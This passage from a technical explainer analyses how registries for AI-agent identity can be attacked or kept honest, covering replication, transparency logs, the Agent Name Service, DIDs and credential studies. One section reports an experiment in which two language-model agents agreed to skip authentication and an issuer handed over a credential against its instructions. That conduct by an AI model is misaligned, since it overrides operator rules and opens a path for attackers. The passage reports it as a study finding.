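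Byzantine replication makes the meeting task 23% slower and the blog post task 6% slower. Alice would probably accept an extra two seconds on a €3,200 order. The fall in throughput is more serious for the Provider's owner. If throughput fell from 100,000 requests a minute to 1,000, the Provider could introduce only about 17 pairs of agents a second. That might be enough for a company's internal registry, but not for a public one with millions of agents.

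The hybrid's average delay combines very different waits. Agents on the Byzantine shard still wait about two and a half seconds, while the rest wait much less. All requests also pass through a new router, which sends each one to the right shard. Laws and colleagues consider compromised controllers and databases in the hybrid, but not a compromised router. At the least, a compromised router could cut an agent off from the registry.

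The 1% figure probably exaggerates how much Byzantine agreement itself slows a registry. The experiment compared two different database products, using RethinkDB for ordinary replication and BigchainDB, which runs on blockchain software, for the Byzantine version. All the replicas also shared one 16-core computer, so they competed for its processor. Castro and Liskov built a Byzantine file service that was only 3% slower than a standard one with no replicas. Their workload was very different, so an agent registry might not do as well, but their result suggests that better software could recover much of the lost speed.

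Other features of the experiment make full protection look easier and faster than it would be. The performance tests replicated only the database, although nine of the 16 attacks came from the controller. Laws and colleagues say a Byzantine controller would have to be custom-built and hard to get right. The delay of 2.452 seconds also depends on all the database replicas sharing a local network. If four independent organisations ran them in different cities, every round of messages would take longer. The measured delay therefore applies to a deployment in which one operator could easily control every replica.

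The throughput tests and the detection example use very different audit rates. In the throughput tests, audits made up a quarter of all traffic, which would be 25,000 a minute on a Provider with 100,000 requests a minute in total. The detection example has only 16 checks a minute. An owner who audits at that lower rate would lose much less than 15% of throughput, but would let through many more attacks before catching one.

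### Why private data remains exposed

Replication, monitoring and auditing do not protect confidentiality. A compromised replica can copy the shop's email address and still answer every question correctly. Its answers will match those of the other replicas, the monitor will find that the database matches the requests, and the auditor will get the expected results.

Replication can make leaks more likely. Duan and Zhang point out in *Practical State Machine Replication with Confidentiality* that every additional replica gives an attacker another chance to find a weak one and read its contents. Suppose each machine has an independent 5% chance of being broken into during a year. A registry on one machine then has a 5% chance each of giving false answers and of leaking. With four Byzantine fault-tolerant replicas, an attacker must break into two machines to corrupt the answers, so the chance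 of false answers falls to 1.4%. But breaking into one is enough to leak the contents, so the chance of a leak rises to 18.5%.

Leaks can also weaken access control. SAGA's one-time keys are technically public keys, but an agent that holds one can use it to request contact. Laws and colleagues classify the theft of these keys from the database as an integrity attack, and they say Byzantine replication prevents all such attacks within its limits. That claim seems too strong here, because a single replica could leak the keys while still following the agreement protocol.

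Monitoring adds another place where data can leak. To compare requests with the database, the monitor reads decrypted traffic, including the passwords users send when they log in. The cloud company's monitor would then need as much protection as the Provider.

Some systems combine replication with confidentiality, but they need more machines. Duan and Zhang describe an earlier design in which one group of replicas agrees on the order of encrypted requests without reading them, and a second group decrypts and executes them. A "privacy firewall" between the two groups, made of a grid of filters, blocks any reply that too few executing replicas agree on. A compromised replica therefore can't leak private data through its replies. To tolerate one fault in each part, the design needs four ordering replicas, three executing replicas and a two-by-two grid of filters, although the ordering replicas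 can double as one row of the grid. Duan and Zhang found weaknesses in this design and built a version that was at least a hundred times faster.

Collecting less data would be simpler. SAGA's Provider already has each user's certificate, so users could log in by signing a random number, and the Provider would have no passwords to leak. The record of who contacted whom is harder to avoid, because the Provider has to know which agent is asking before it can apply a contact policy.

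## Can a public log keep a registry honest?

An audit will miss a registry that gives false answers only to the chair shop's customers. A transparency log is designed to catch this. The registry must publish every record it issues in one public, append-only list, and Alice's agent accepts a record only with proof that it is on the list. To give her agent a false key for the shop, the registry would have to publish that key where the shop can see it. This works only if somebody watches the list and if the shop and Alice's agent see the same one.

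### How the proofs work

Alice's agent can't download the whole list for every purchase, so the log's operator condenses it with a hash function *H*. A function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same number.

Suppose the log holds four records, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and *C* belongs to the chair shop. The operator hashes each record to get *h*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>, *h*<sub>C</sub> and *h*<sub>D</sub>. It then hashes these in pairs to get *h*<sub>AB</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>) and *h*<sub>CD</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>C</sub>, *h*<sub>D</sub>). Finally, it hashes those two results to get the root of the tree, *R*<sub>4</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>AB</sub>, *h*<sub>CD</sub>). The operator signs the root and the number of records together, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

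To prove that *C* is in the log, the operator sends Alice's agent *h*<sub>D</sub> and *h*<sub>AB</sub>. The agent then does the following:

1. It hashes *C* to get *h*<sub>C</sub>.
2. It combines *h*<sub>C</sub> with *h*<sub>D</sub> to get *h*<sub>CD</sub>.
3. It combines *h*<sub>AB</sub> with *h*<sub>CD</sub> to get a root.
4. It compares this root with the one in the checkpoint.

The two hashes from the operator are an inclusion proof. If the operator has changed one character of *C* since signing the checkpoint, the roots won't match. Each extra hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of *n* records needs at most ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is at most 640 bytes (20 hashes) for a million records and 960 bytes (30 hashes) for a billion.

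A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records and never changed or removed any. Suppose the log grows from four records to eight. The new root is *R*<sub>8</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>4</sub>, *h*<sub>EFGH</sub>), where *h*<sub>EFGH</sub> covers the four new records. Anyone who kept *R*<sub>4</sub> can ask for *h*<sub>EFGH</sub> and check that the two combine to give *R*<sub>8</sub>. The check would fail if the operator had deleted the shop's record. Most consistency proofs need several hashes, but they also stay short as the log grows.

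### What a log cannot prove

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the record is true. If Mallory corrupts the registry and adds a record that links the shop's name to *pk*<sub>M</sub>, Alice's agent will receive a valid proof and pay. The shop's protection is a monitor, a program that reads every new entry and raises an alarm when it finds one the shop didn't request. An hourly monitor might catch the record too late for Alice, but it would protect later customers. The signed checkpoint would also help the shop prove that the false record was in the log.

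The proof also does not show that a record is current. If the shop revokes a stolen key at 10:00, the old record stays in the log and its inclusion proof never expires. Alice's agent needs a separate, recent statement that the key has not been revoked.

The operator can also equivocate by keeping two logs, showing Alice's agent the one with the false record and the shop the one without it. Each log has its own checkpoints, signed with the same key, and every proof is valid within its own log. No consistency proof can connect the two trees, so the operator would have to keep showing each party the same log from then on. But if the shop and Alice's agent never compare checkpoints, neither will notice.

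Independent parties called witnesses do this comparison for them. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed, and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. Alice's agent accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose an agent accepts a checkpoint only if at least *t* of *n* witnesses have signed it, and up to *f* of the witnesses may be dishonest. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting checkpoints, but a dishonest one may sign both, so the two checkpoints can collect at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f* signatures. The operator needs 2*t* signatures to get both accepted, which is impossible if 2*t* > *n* + *f*. If dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign, the honest ones must be able to supply *t* signatures alone, so *t* can be at most *n* − *f*. Together, these conditions require *n* > 3*f*, the same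 threshold as for Byzantine replicas. With four witnesses, an agent that requires three signatures can therefore tolerate one dishonest witness.

A witness does far less work than a replica. It stores one checkpoint for each log and doesn't need to read the records, so separate organisations could realistically run witnesses. But a witness would sign a checkpoint that covers a false record, so the shop would still need a monitor.

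### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency applies this idea to web certificates. It was introduced in response to the DigiNotar break-in, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Several organisations run public logs, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it has signed timestamps from at least two of them. Each timestamp is a log operator's promise to publish the certificate soon, so requiring two gives some protection if one operator breaks its promise.

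The system has caught serious mistakes. In 2015, Google learned from the logs that the certificate authority Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. But mistakes can go unnoticed when the owner of a name isn't watching the logs, as a 2025 case shows.

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Between 18 February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. Nobody raised the matter publicly until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate, when someone posted about it on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two private reports, and they began to investigate on 3 September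 after a third report appeared on a public mailing list.

By 1 September, Fina had revoked nine of the certificates, five of them within about half an hour of issue. The other three, including one from 24 May, remained valid until Fina revoked them on 4 September.

To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and victims whose software trusted Fina. A public *Incident Report* pointed out that Microsoft's root programme trusted Fina, so Windows machines were the main concern. Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

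Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, since it runs a log and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It admits to three failures of its own. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it had too little filtering to cope with the many legitimate certificates, and the alerts were so noisy that it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. It also calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up domain names don't require proof of logging, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them.

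The log was much more useful once somebody checked it. Cloudflare, unlike DigiNotar's investigators, could get a list of the certificates from it. It had nine of them 15 minutes after declaring an incident, soon found the rest, and could check that nobody had issued others for its names.

### Key transparency

Reading a whole log to protect one name is wasteful, and a public list of every name may reveal more than the names' owners want. Key transparency, which WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use for their users' encryption keys, addresses both problems. The operator uses a secret key to calculate one fixed position in the tree for each user, so outsiders can't work out who is in the directory. A short proof shows which encryption key that position currently holds.

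The chair shop's software could fetch this proof for its own name every few minutes and compare the key with the one it generated. It wouldn't need to read anyone else's records, and it would avoid both Cloudflare's noise problem and the problem of outdated inclusion proofs. But the operator could still show the shop one tree and Alice's agent another, so key transparency needs witnesses or some other way to compare roots.

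### How the 2026 Agent Name Service uses a log

The Agent Name Service became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced 11 supporting organisations. The design has changed greatly since the 2025 paper. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), builds each name from only a version number and a domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.sales.shop.example. The project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the published specifications as drafts under active development.

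Under the April draft, the chair shop would register its sales agent like this:

1. The shop sends a registration authority its domain name, a version number, the agent's address and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The registration authority sets a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can complete, such as adding a particular DNS record.
3. The authority obtains two certificates for the shop. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and a private one issues an identity certificate for the versioned name.
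4. The authority signs a record of the registration, and the log's operator adds it to the log. Nobody can undo this step.
5. The shop receives the certificates and publishes DNS records, one of which points to its log entry.

Alice's agent decides how much to check. At the "Bronze" level, it verifies only the web certificate. At "Silver", it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint that the shop publishes in DNS, and at "Gold", it also checks the log. The shop can attach a receipt containing an inclusion proof and the log's signature, so Alice's agent can complete the Gold check without contacting the log.

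The receipt helps only if the agent has the log's real key. The verifier in GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source implementation, can use a stored key or fetch one from the log's own website. An agent that fetches the key from Mallory's website will successfully verify Mallory's log. Similarly, *ans-verify 0.1.3*, a library for these checks, accepts a log at any address the DNS record lists, unless the developer supplies a list of trusted ones.

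The Gold check is also easy to avoid. If the log is unreachable and the shop hasn't attached a receipt, Courtney and colleagues let Alice's agent fall back to the Silver checks and record the downgrade. An attacker who controls her network connection could force this downgrade by blocking the log and leaving out the receipt. Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates without proof of logging, and Alice's agent would need an equally strict rule for a €3,200 payment.

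### Who runs the authority and the log?

Any organisation may run a registration authority, a log, or both, and several of each can coexist. The table shows what Mallory could do by taking over different parts of the system.

| What Mallory controls | What Mallory can do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Obtain an identity certificate in another agent's name | A DNS record that the real owner controls, or a monitor if the authority logs the registration |
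| Log | Hide a revocation, or show different people different logs | Comparing checkpoints |
| Both | Forge a registration and show it only to the victim | Comparing checkpoints |
| The shop's DNS account | Pass the domain check and register as the shop | A new log entry that the shop didn't request |

The two certificates protect Alice better than the 2025 design does. When her agent contacts the shop, the shop's server presents its web certificate, so Mallory would need both a false registration and a fraudulent web certificate to take the payment.

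The shop has less protection against false customers. The shop's agent checks a caller's identity certificate against the private certificate authority, but as the April draft describes the connection, only the caller consults the log. If Mallory controls the registration authority, Mallory could obtain a certificate in the name of Alice's agent, keep it out of the log, and order chairs on Alice's account. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, says the receiving side can also check the caller's registration, which would force Mallory to log the certificate.

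The project's design document, *Agent Name Service*, describes another defence. An agent's owner can publish the fingerprint of the agent's identity certificate in a DNS record that the registration authority must not be able to change. A corrupt authority could still issue a false certificate, but the certificate wouldn't match the record. This protects agents that look up the record and can verify its signature, and it moves some of the trust to whoever controls the domain.

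A corrupt log operator may be able to invent records as well as hide or rearrange them. The log's software is supposed to reject any registration that lacks a registration authority's signature, but Courtney and colleagues say that outsiders must be able to verify entries without the keys for those signatures. A client that relies on the log's signature alone would therefore accept an invented record. Their most thorough procedure also checks a signature from the registration authority.

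The draft doesn't require witnesses. It relies mainly on publishing the log's root hash on a shared ledger that neither the authority nor the log's operator controls. If Alice's agent and the shop's monitor both compared their checkpoints with the ledger, they would notice a second log. But Courtney and colleagues don't list publication among the duties of a conforming log, and none of the five steps in their verification procedure involves checking the ledger. They acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the authority and the log's operator collude, and that a single company running both could forge records without any independent check.

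This matters now because a system with many authorities is still future work. According to It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*, GoDaddy was already running the service on its existing certificate and DNS systems before the Linux Foundation became involved. A shop that also keeps its domain and DNS records with GoDaddy could depend on one company for all three levels of checking. GoDaddy says the log works "without requiring trust in any single database". That claim is reasonable for detecting changes to old records, if somebody has kept an earlier checkpoint, but it doesn't cover a record that was false from the start.

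### What happens after a false registration?

Suppose Mallory takes over the shop's DNS account for an hour, passes the domain check without forging anything, and registers a new sales agent. Courtney and colleagues require the authority to revoke the existing registration when a different operator registers the same domain name. This rule makes sense when a domain is sold, but here it cancels the real shop's registration and leaves Mallory's active. The shop will probably notice, though, when its certificate stops working.

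If the shop has never registered an agent, it has no registration to lose, so it may not notice Mallory's. It would have to monitor the log for its domain. The interface in the *Agent Name Service* document lets users filter new events by provider or time, but Mallory's registration would appear under a different provider, so the shop would have to read every event. At 1,000 registrations an hour, the capacity the draft sets for an authority, and 2 kilobytes each, a monitor would download about 48 megabytes a day, which should be manageable. A company could easily offer this monitoring to thousands of shops.

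Noise could be a problem again, because every change to an agent's software requires a new registration. A shop that updates its agent twice a week would create about 100 legitimate entries a year. But the shop receives a certificate each time, so its monitor could keep a list of those certificates' fingerprints and raise an alarm only for a certificate that isn't on the list. That is simpler than asking a person to review every entry.

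The draft also provides for monitors that compare agents' live DNS records with the log. The target is to detect changes within 24 hours. Monitors can report a mismatch but can't revoke anything. The registration authority must wait for reports from more than one monitor and then confirm the mismatch against the log. In the April draft, the authority then publishes a suppression notice, and search services remove the agent from their results. In the design document, it publishes a warning instead, and the agent's certificates remain valid.

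This procedure works well when an attacker has altered a DNS record and the log is correct. It handles false log entries poorly, because the authority that made the entry also judges the complaint, using the log as evidence. But each entry identifies which of the authority's servers processed it, so investigators could find everything a compromised server had registered. Courtney and colleagues leave the rules for settling disputes to future work.

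Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. GoDaddy's implementation issues signed statements of an agent's status that are valid for an hour, so a thief could keep using a stolen key for up to an hour after the shop revokes it.

### Governance and the June 2026 review

A five-person technical committee oversees the specification and code. According to Rudra, three of the first members come from GoDaddy, and the others are Ken Huang, of the 2025 paper, and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online. The committee must hold an election within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. This should limit GoDaddy's control over the rules, but it doesn't give the other members control over GoDaddy's servers and keys.

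CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June 2026 found mock cryptography in the "reference implementation", but it doesn't specify which code this was. The finding doesn't fit the implementation GoDaddy published in May, which is now the project's main codebase. By mid-June, that software produced real digital signatures and hash-tree receipts, and its verifier checked both. The reviewers may have meant the prototype of the 2025 design.

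GoDaddy's code had a different weakness in June. Its quick-start settings accepted any DNS records without checking them, and the developers listed the real test of domain control as work still to do. A registry running the code unchanged could have issued Mallory a genuine signature and a valid receipt for shop.example. GoDaddy's own service checks domains with the company's existing system, so the weakness may affect only registries set up from the published code.

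## Can an agent prove its identity without any registry?

A transparency log can expose a registry that gives out a false key, though often too late to protect the first victim. Self-certifying identifiers prevent the substitution because anyone can check a key against the identifier itself. An agent can therefore prove to a stranger, without a registry, that it controls a particular identifier. But this doesn't prove that the identifier belongs to the chair shop, and nearly all designs that try to establish who owns an identifier bring back some kind of authority.

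### An identifier made from a key

Suppose the chair shop computes *I* = *H*(*pk*), the hash of its public key, and prints *I* on its invoices. Alice has an old invoice and copies *I* into her agent's settings. When her agent next contacts the shop, they proceed as follows:

1. The shop's agent sends its public key *pk*.
2. Alice's agent computes *H*(*pk*) and compares the result with *I*.
3. If the two match, Alice's agent sends a random number, and the shop's agent signs it.
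4. Alice's agent checks the signature with *pk*.

The key can come from anyone, even a server that Mallory runs. Mallory can't replace it, because a different key would have a different hash and finding two keys with the same hash is infeasible. In a draft standard for such identifiers, Reed, Sabadello and colleagues make checking them without a third party central to the definition.

These steps prove that the other agent holds the private key behind *I*, but Alice still has to know that *I* is the shop's identifier. An old invoice is good evidence of that, but a search result isn't, because Mallory can generate a key pair, compute an identifier from it and advertise that identifier as the chair shop's. All four steps would then succeed, and Mallory would receive the €3,200. The method therefore protects Alice when she deals with suppliers she already knows, but not when she looks for new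 ones.

People also find these identifiers hard to compare. A busy office manager who sees ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz may check only the first six characters. Each character has 32 possible values, so Mallory could match those six after about a billion attempts, which is feasible on ordinary computers. Alice's agent compares all 24 characters, so the risk arises when a person copies or approves the identifier.

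### Zooko's triangle

In 2001, the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that the names in a system can have at most two of three properties:

- **Human-meaningful:** people can recognise and remember the name.
- **Secure:** the name leads only to its rightful owner, even when attackers interfere.
- **Decentralised:** no single authority decides who owns which name.

This is known as Zooko's triangle. The name shop.example is meaningful and fairly secure, but a domain registry decides who holds it. The identifier *I* is secure and needs no authority, but means nothing to a human. If agents choose their own display names, the names are meaningful and decentralised, but Mallory can choose "Chair Shop" too.

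The triangle is an unproven rule of thumb. To be an exception, a system would need a single name that has all three properties for everyone who uses it. Pairing two names isn't enough. For example, each account on the network behind the social media service Bluesky has a readable handle and a permanent identifier, according to AT Protocol's *account recovery* page. The handle is a domain name, so anyone who starts from it still depends on the domain name system to find the right identifier.

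Alice could also label *I* "chair shop" in her own agent's settings. Nobody else can reassign that label, but it has no meaning outside her office. If her agent buys mostly from regular suppliers, this may be all she needs. Some blockchains offer a stronger alternative, a shared list on which the first person to register a name owns it. Even if no single party controls the list, Mallory could register the shop's name before the shop does.

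### Replacing a key without changing the identifier

If *I* is the hash of one key, the shop can never replace that key without giving up *I*. One solution is for the shop to use the old key to sign a statement that names the new one. But if Mallory has stolen the old key, Mallory can sign such a statement too and lock the shop out for good.

KERI, the design by Smith, has the shop choose its next key before it needs it, a technique called pre-rotation. In its simplest form, it works like this:

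1. The shop generates two key pairs, (*sk*<sub>0</sub>, *pk*<sub>0</sub>) and (*sk*<sub>1</sub>, *pk*<sub>1</sub>). It keeps *sk*<sub>1</sub> offline and shows *pk*<sub>1</sub> to nobody.
2. It writes an opening record that contains *pk*<sub>0</sub> and the hash *H*(*pk*<sub>1</sub>), and signs it with *sk*<sub>0</sub>. It computes its identifier from this record.
3. It uses *sk*<sub>0</sub> for everyday signatures.
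4. To replace that key, it generates a third pair and publishes a second record, which contains *pk*<sub>1</sub>, the hash *H*(*pk*<sub>2</sub>) and a hash of the opening record. It signs the second record with *sk*<sub>1</sub>.
5. Alice's agent checks that *pk*<sub>1</sub> matches the hash in the opening record and that the signature is valid. From then on it accepts *pk*<sub>1</sub> instead of *pk*<sub>0</sub>.

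If Mallory steals *sk*<sub>0</sub>, Mallory can sign messages as the shop until the shop replaces the key. Mallory can't replace it, because that requires *sk*<sub>1</sub>, which the shop has never used. The records form a key event log, and Smith points out that any server may store and distribute the log because readers can check every entry themselves.

A dishonest server could still give Alice's agent an old copy of the log that ends before the replacement. Every signature in it would be valid, so the agent would keep accepting the stolen key. Mallory could also steal *sk*<sub>1</sub> after the shop has switched to *pk*<sub>2</sub> and use it to write a rival second record that commits to Mallory's own key. An agent that already has the real log would reject the rival record, but a new customer couldn't tell which came first.

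This is why KERI has witnesses. The shop names them in its log, and each one signs a receipt for the first version it sees of each record and rejects any conflicting version. Alice's agent accepts a record only if it has enough receipts, and the number needed is calculated in the same way as for a transparency log's witnesses. But receipts don't prove that a log is up to date, so the agent should also ask several witnesses for the latest record. Smith calls the receipted log a secondary root of trust because the shop can replace one witness with another.

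With pre-rotation, the shop has nobody to appeal to if it loses its keys. If a fire destroys both the current key and the next one, the shop can no longer use its identifier, and if Mallory steals both, Mallory controls it. The operator of a central registry could check the shop's company papers and issue a new key. Many small businesses would probably value this way of recovering an identifier more than protection from a dishonest registry.

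### Who could change the key that Alice's agent receives?

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) come in many types, called methods. Software uses the method's name, which appears after "did:", to determine how to find the document that holds the agent's keys. Only some methods are self-certifying, so we can infer little from the word "decentralised" about whom Alice's agent has to trust.

| Method | How the identifier is formed | Who could change the answer | What they could do |
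|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | From the public key itself | Nobody | Nothing, but the shop can never replace its key |
| did:web | From a domain name | Whoever controls the domain or its web server | Substitute any key |
| did:webvh | From a hash of the first log entry, plus a domain name | Whoever controls the domain or its web server | Withhold the log or serve an old copy |
| did:plc | From a hash of the first signed record | The operator of a central directory | Withhold records, or choose the wrong one of two conflicting histories |
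| did:ethr | From an account on the Ethereum blockchain | A group large enough to control the ledger, or the operator of the server that reads it for the agent | Block or reverse a change of key; a dishonest server could also invent one |

With did:web, "whoever controls the domain controls the identity", according to OpenVTC's *did:webvh* guide, so it protects Alice no better than the web does. *The did:webvh DID Method* (Curran, Jordan and colleagues) adds a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one and a signature from a key that the shop has authorised. A thief who takes over the domain can't add a valid entry without such a key. Pre-rotation and witnesses are optional, so Alice's agent can't assume that the shop uses them. The shop may also publish a plain did:web version at the same address for older software, and an agent that uses this version loses the protection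 of the log.

The did:plc method, which most Bluesky accounts use, is the most instructive for agent registries because its central directory can do little to falsify records. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) requires the owner to sign the first record, and the identifier is the first 24 characters of that record's hash. Those characters encode 120 bits, so Mallory would need around 2<sup>120</sup> attempts to find another first record whose hash matches the chair shop's identifier. The owner lists between one and five keys in order of authority. If a thief uses a lower-ranked key to change the record, the owner has 72 hours to undo the change with a higher-ranked one.

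That recovery rule gives the directory some power because the directory supplies the timestamps. Suppose the shop opened its account through a hosting company, then moved away and removed the company's key. *Design for P2P timestamping guardrails for DID:PLC* explains that a directory willing to backdate a record could help someone with that old key take the account back. The directory can't do this alone because it doesn't hold any of the shop's keys. The directory is a central registry, but it is only a small part of the root of trust for key binding.

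### Credentials need an issuer

None of these methods proves that *I* belongs to a chair shop. Many agent designs fill that gap with verifiable credentials. The company register in Alice's country might sign a statement that whoever controls *I* is Example Chairs Ltd. The register is the issuer, the shop holds the credential, and Alice's agent is the verifier. The agent checks the issuer's signature, confirms that the credential names *I*, makes the shop prove that it holds the matching key, and checks that the credential is still valid. It must also decide whether it trusts the issuer.

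| Party | How it could mislead Alice's agent |
|---|---|
| The issuer | Sign a credential for Mallory's identifier, or refuse one to the real shop |
| Whoever publishes the list of revoked credentials | Hide a revocation, or report one that never happened |
| Whoever maintains the agent's list of trusted issuers | Add a dishonest issuer |
| The shop | Show its good credentials and leave out the bad ones |

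An issuer therefore has much the same power as a certificate authority, but there are some differences. The shop can show a credential without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn who the shop's customers are. If the identifier supports key replacement, the shop can change its key without asking for a new credential. Alice can also require credentials from two unrelated issuers, such as the company register and the shop's bank, so that Mallory would have to deceive or corrupt both.

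Curran and colleagues suggest a way to judge an issuer that the verifier has never heard of. In their example, an importer receives a mining company's signed statement about a shipment. The importer looks up the company's credentials and finds a permit from an unfamiliar mining authority, then looks up that authority's credentials and finds one from a government it recognises. Curran and colleagues compare this to following a chain of certificates, except that the participants manage the chain themselves. The chain still has to end at a party the importer already trusts.

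Standards bodies are adapting these tools for agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey from April, describes two efforts. MCP-I applies DIDs and verifiable credentials to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, and its developers donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026. The draft did:trail method has separate identifier types for organisations, agents and self-signed identities, but the plan still includes a registry, since TRAIL stands for "Trust Registry for AI Identity Layer".

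Otsuka and colleagues also point out that these systems authenticate an agent's key or token, not its behaviour. If someone copies the agent's software along with its key, no signature check can distinguish the copy from the original.

### What happened when language models ran the checks?

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a working version of this idea. They set up two organisations with two agents each, using different agent frameworks. Each agent had a DID on a shared ledger and a digital wallet for its credentials. A freshly installed agent received a basic credential from the software that deployed it, then exchanged this for a fuller one from an issuing agent in the same organisation. Agents from different organisations used the fuller credentials to authenticate each other over A2A.

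Unusually, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues let the language models run the procedure. Ordinary software produced and checked the signatures, but each model worked from written instructions for the sequence of steps and decided what to send and when to stop. The researchers wanted the models to be able to judge free-text credentials, such as a written reference, which a fixed program can't interpret.

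The tests covered several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, with 100 attempts per model at each organisation's internal procedure and 10 at the cross-company one. GPT-4.1 almost always succeeded in one organisation and across companies, but it often failed in the other organisation, even though the two organisations' instructions were nearly identical. Some agents lost track of data they had already received. Others authenticated successfully but then kept waiting for a message that would never arrive. Several models made small changes to a credential as they passed it along, such as dropping or misspelling a field, which invalidated the signature.

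Those failures were safe because they gave nobody unauthorized access. In the one unsafe failure in more than 800 attempts, an agent failed to authenticate itself, the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough, and the issuer handed over the credential against its instructions. Nobody was attacking the system, but an attacker could propose the same shortcut in every conversation, with a plausible excuse each time.

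Newer models would probably make fewer clerical mistakes than these did. But Alice's agent gains nothing from letting a model decide whether to check a signature, when a few lines of ordinary code will check it every time. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and plan to move credential handling into conventional software, leaving the model to decide when to start a conversation, what to disclose and how to interpret the claims.

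The paper names the ledger as the technical root of trust and the credential issuers as the organisational one, and it says that how agents should identify trustworthy issuers remains unresolved. The experiment used a public test ledger run by the Canadian province of British Columbia. Neither organisation operated any part of it, so each depended on an outside operator for the other's keys, much as it would with a registry.

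### How much does it cost?

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar design on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Each agent has two key pairs. Its owner keeps an administrative key for changing the DID document, while the agent uses an operational key for everyday signatures, so someone who breaks into the agent can't take over its identifier.

AgentDID also tests whether an agent is fit to work at that moment. The verifier sends a small task, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash, and times the answer. The two agents can also compare hashes of their conversation so far to detect whether either has lost part of it. These checks show that a working agent replied, but Mallory's agent could pass the task to a more capable agent and return its answer.

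| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering a DID | 15.37 seconds and about $0.88 at average Ethereum prices |
| Size of one credential | 1.23 kilobytes |
| Authenticating an agent | About 6.5 seconds |
| Authentication plus the tests of its current state | About 13.5 seconds |
| Completed checks per second, one pair of agents | 0.07 |
| Completed checks per second, 50 pairs at once | 3.25 |

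The total time barely changed as the number of pairs rose from one to 50. But Xu and colleagues aim to serve millions of agents, and 50 pairs is too few to show where the system would start to slow down.

Authentication took 6.5 seconds, about 20 times as long as the third of a second that SAGA's central Provider added to a task. Xu and colleagues attribute most of that time to querying the blockchain. In the experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, looking up DIDs and running the cryptographic tools took less than 1% of the total time, so AgentDID's particular ledger and software may cause much of its delay. Alice would hardly mind waiting 13.5 seconds for a €3,200 order, but such delays would slow down an agent that contacts hundreds of unfamiliar agents an hour.

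The paper's full title calls its authentication "trustless", but its security proof still relies on trusted parties. Xu and colleagues assume that owners set up identities correctly and that issuers issue credentials correctly. The issuers' work is demanding and includes testing an agent's tools, running benchmarks and identifying its language model from a hidden pattern in its text. Partway through the proof, Xu and colleagues also assume that agents always receive the right key for a DID, which isn't among the four assumptions they list in the theorem. A conventional design makes the same assumption about its registry.

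### Tying an agent to a responsible person

An identifier doesn't help Alice recover her money unless it leads to somebody she can hold responsible. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine four kinds of evidence in what they call the ABCD framework:

- an algorithmic fingerprint, which includes a hash of the agent's model;
- a behavioural fingerprint, such as how quickly the agent responds and how often it refuses requests;
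- a cryptographic identity, in the form of a self-certifying DID;
- a delegation, in which a human owner signs a statement of what the agent may do and for how long.

Ramil and colleagues prove theorems about the design and work through an example, but report no experiments. In the example, an owner lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the response time changes by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When it reaches 280 milliseconds, the owner suspects that someone has replaced the model. A replacement that responded in 230 milliseconds would pass this test, and Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the system can detect only changes large enough to cross a threshold.

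The owner then tries to cancel the agent's authority while a $50,000 trade is waiting. Trades above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks on the ledger, or about 13 minutes, and a cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final. The owner therefore has 44 blocks, just under nine minutes, to notice the problem and act. A company with staff on duty could do that easily, but Alice might be away.

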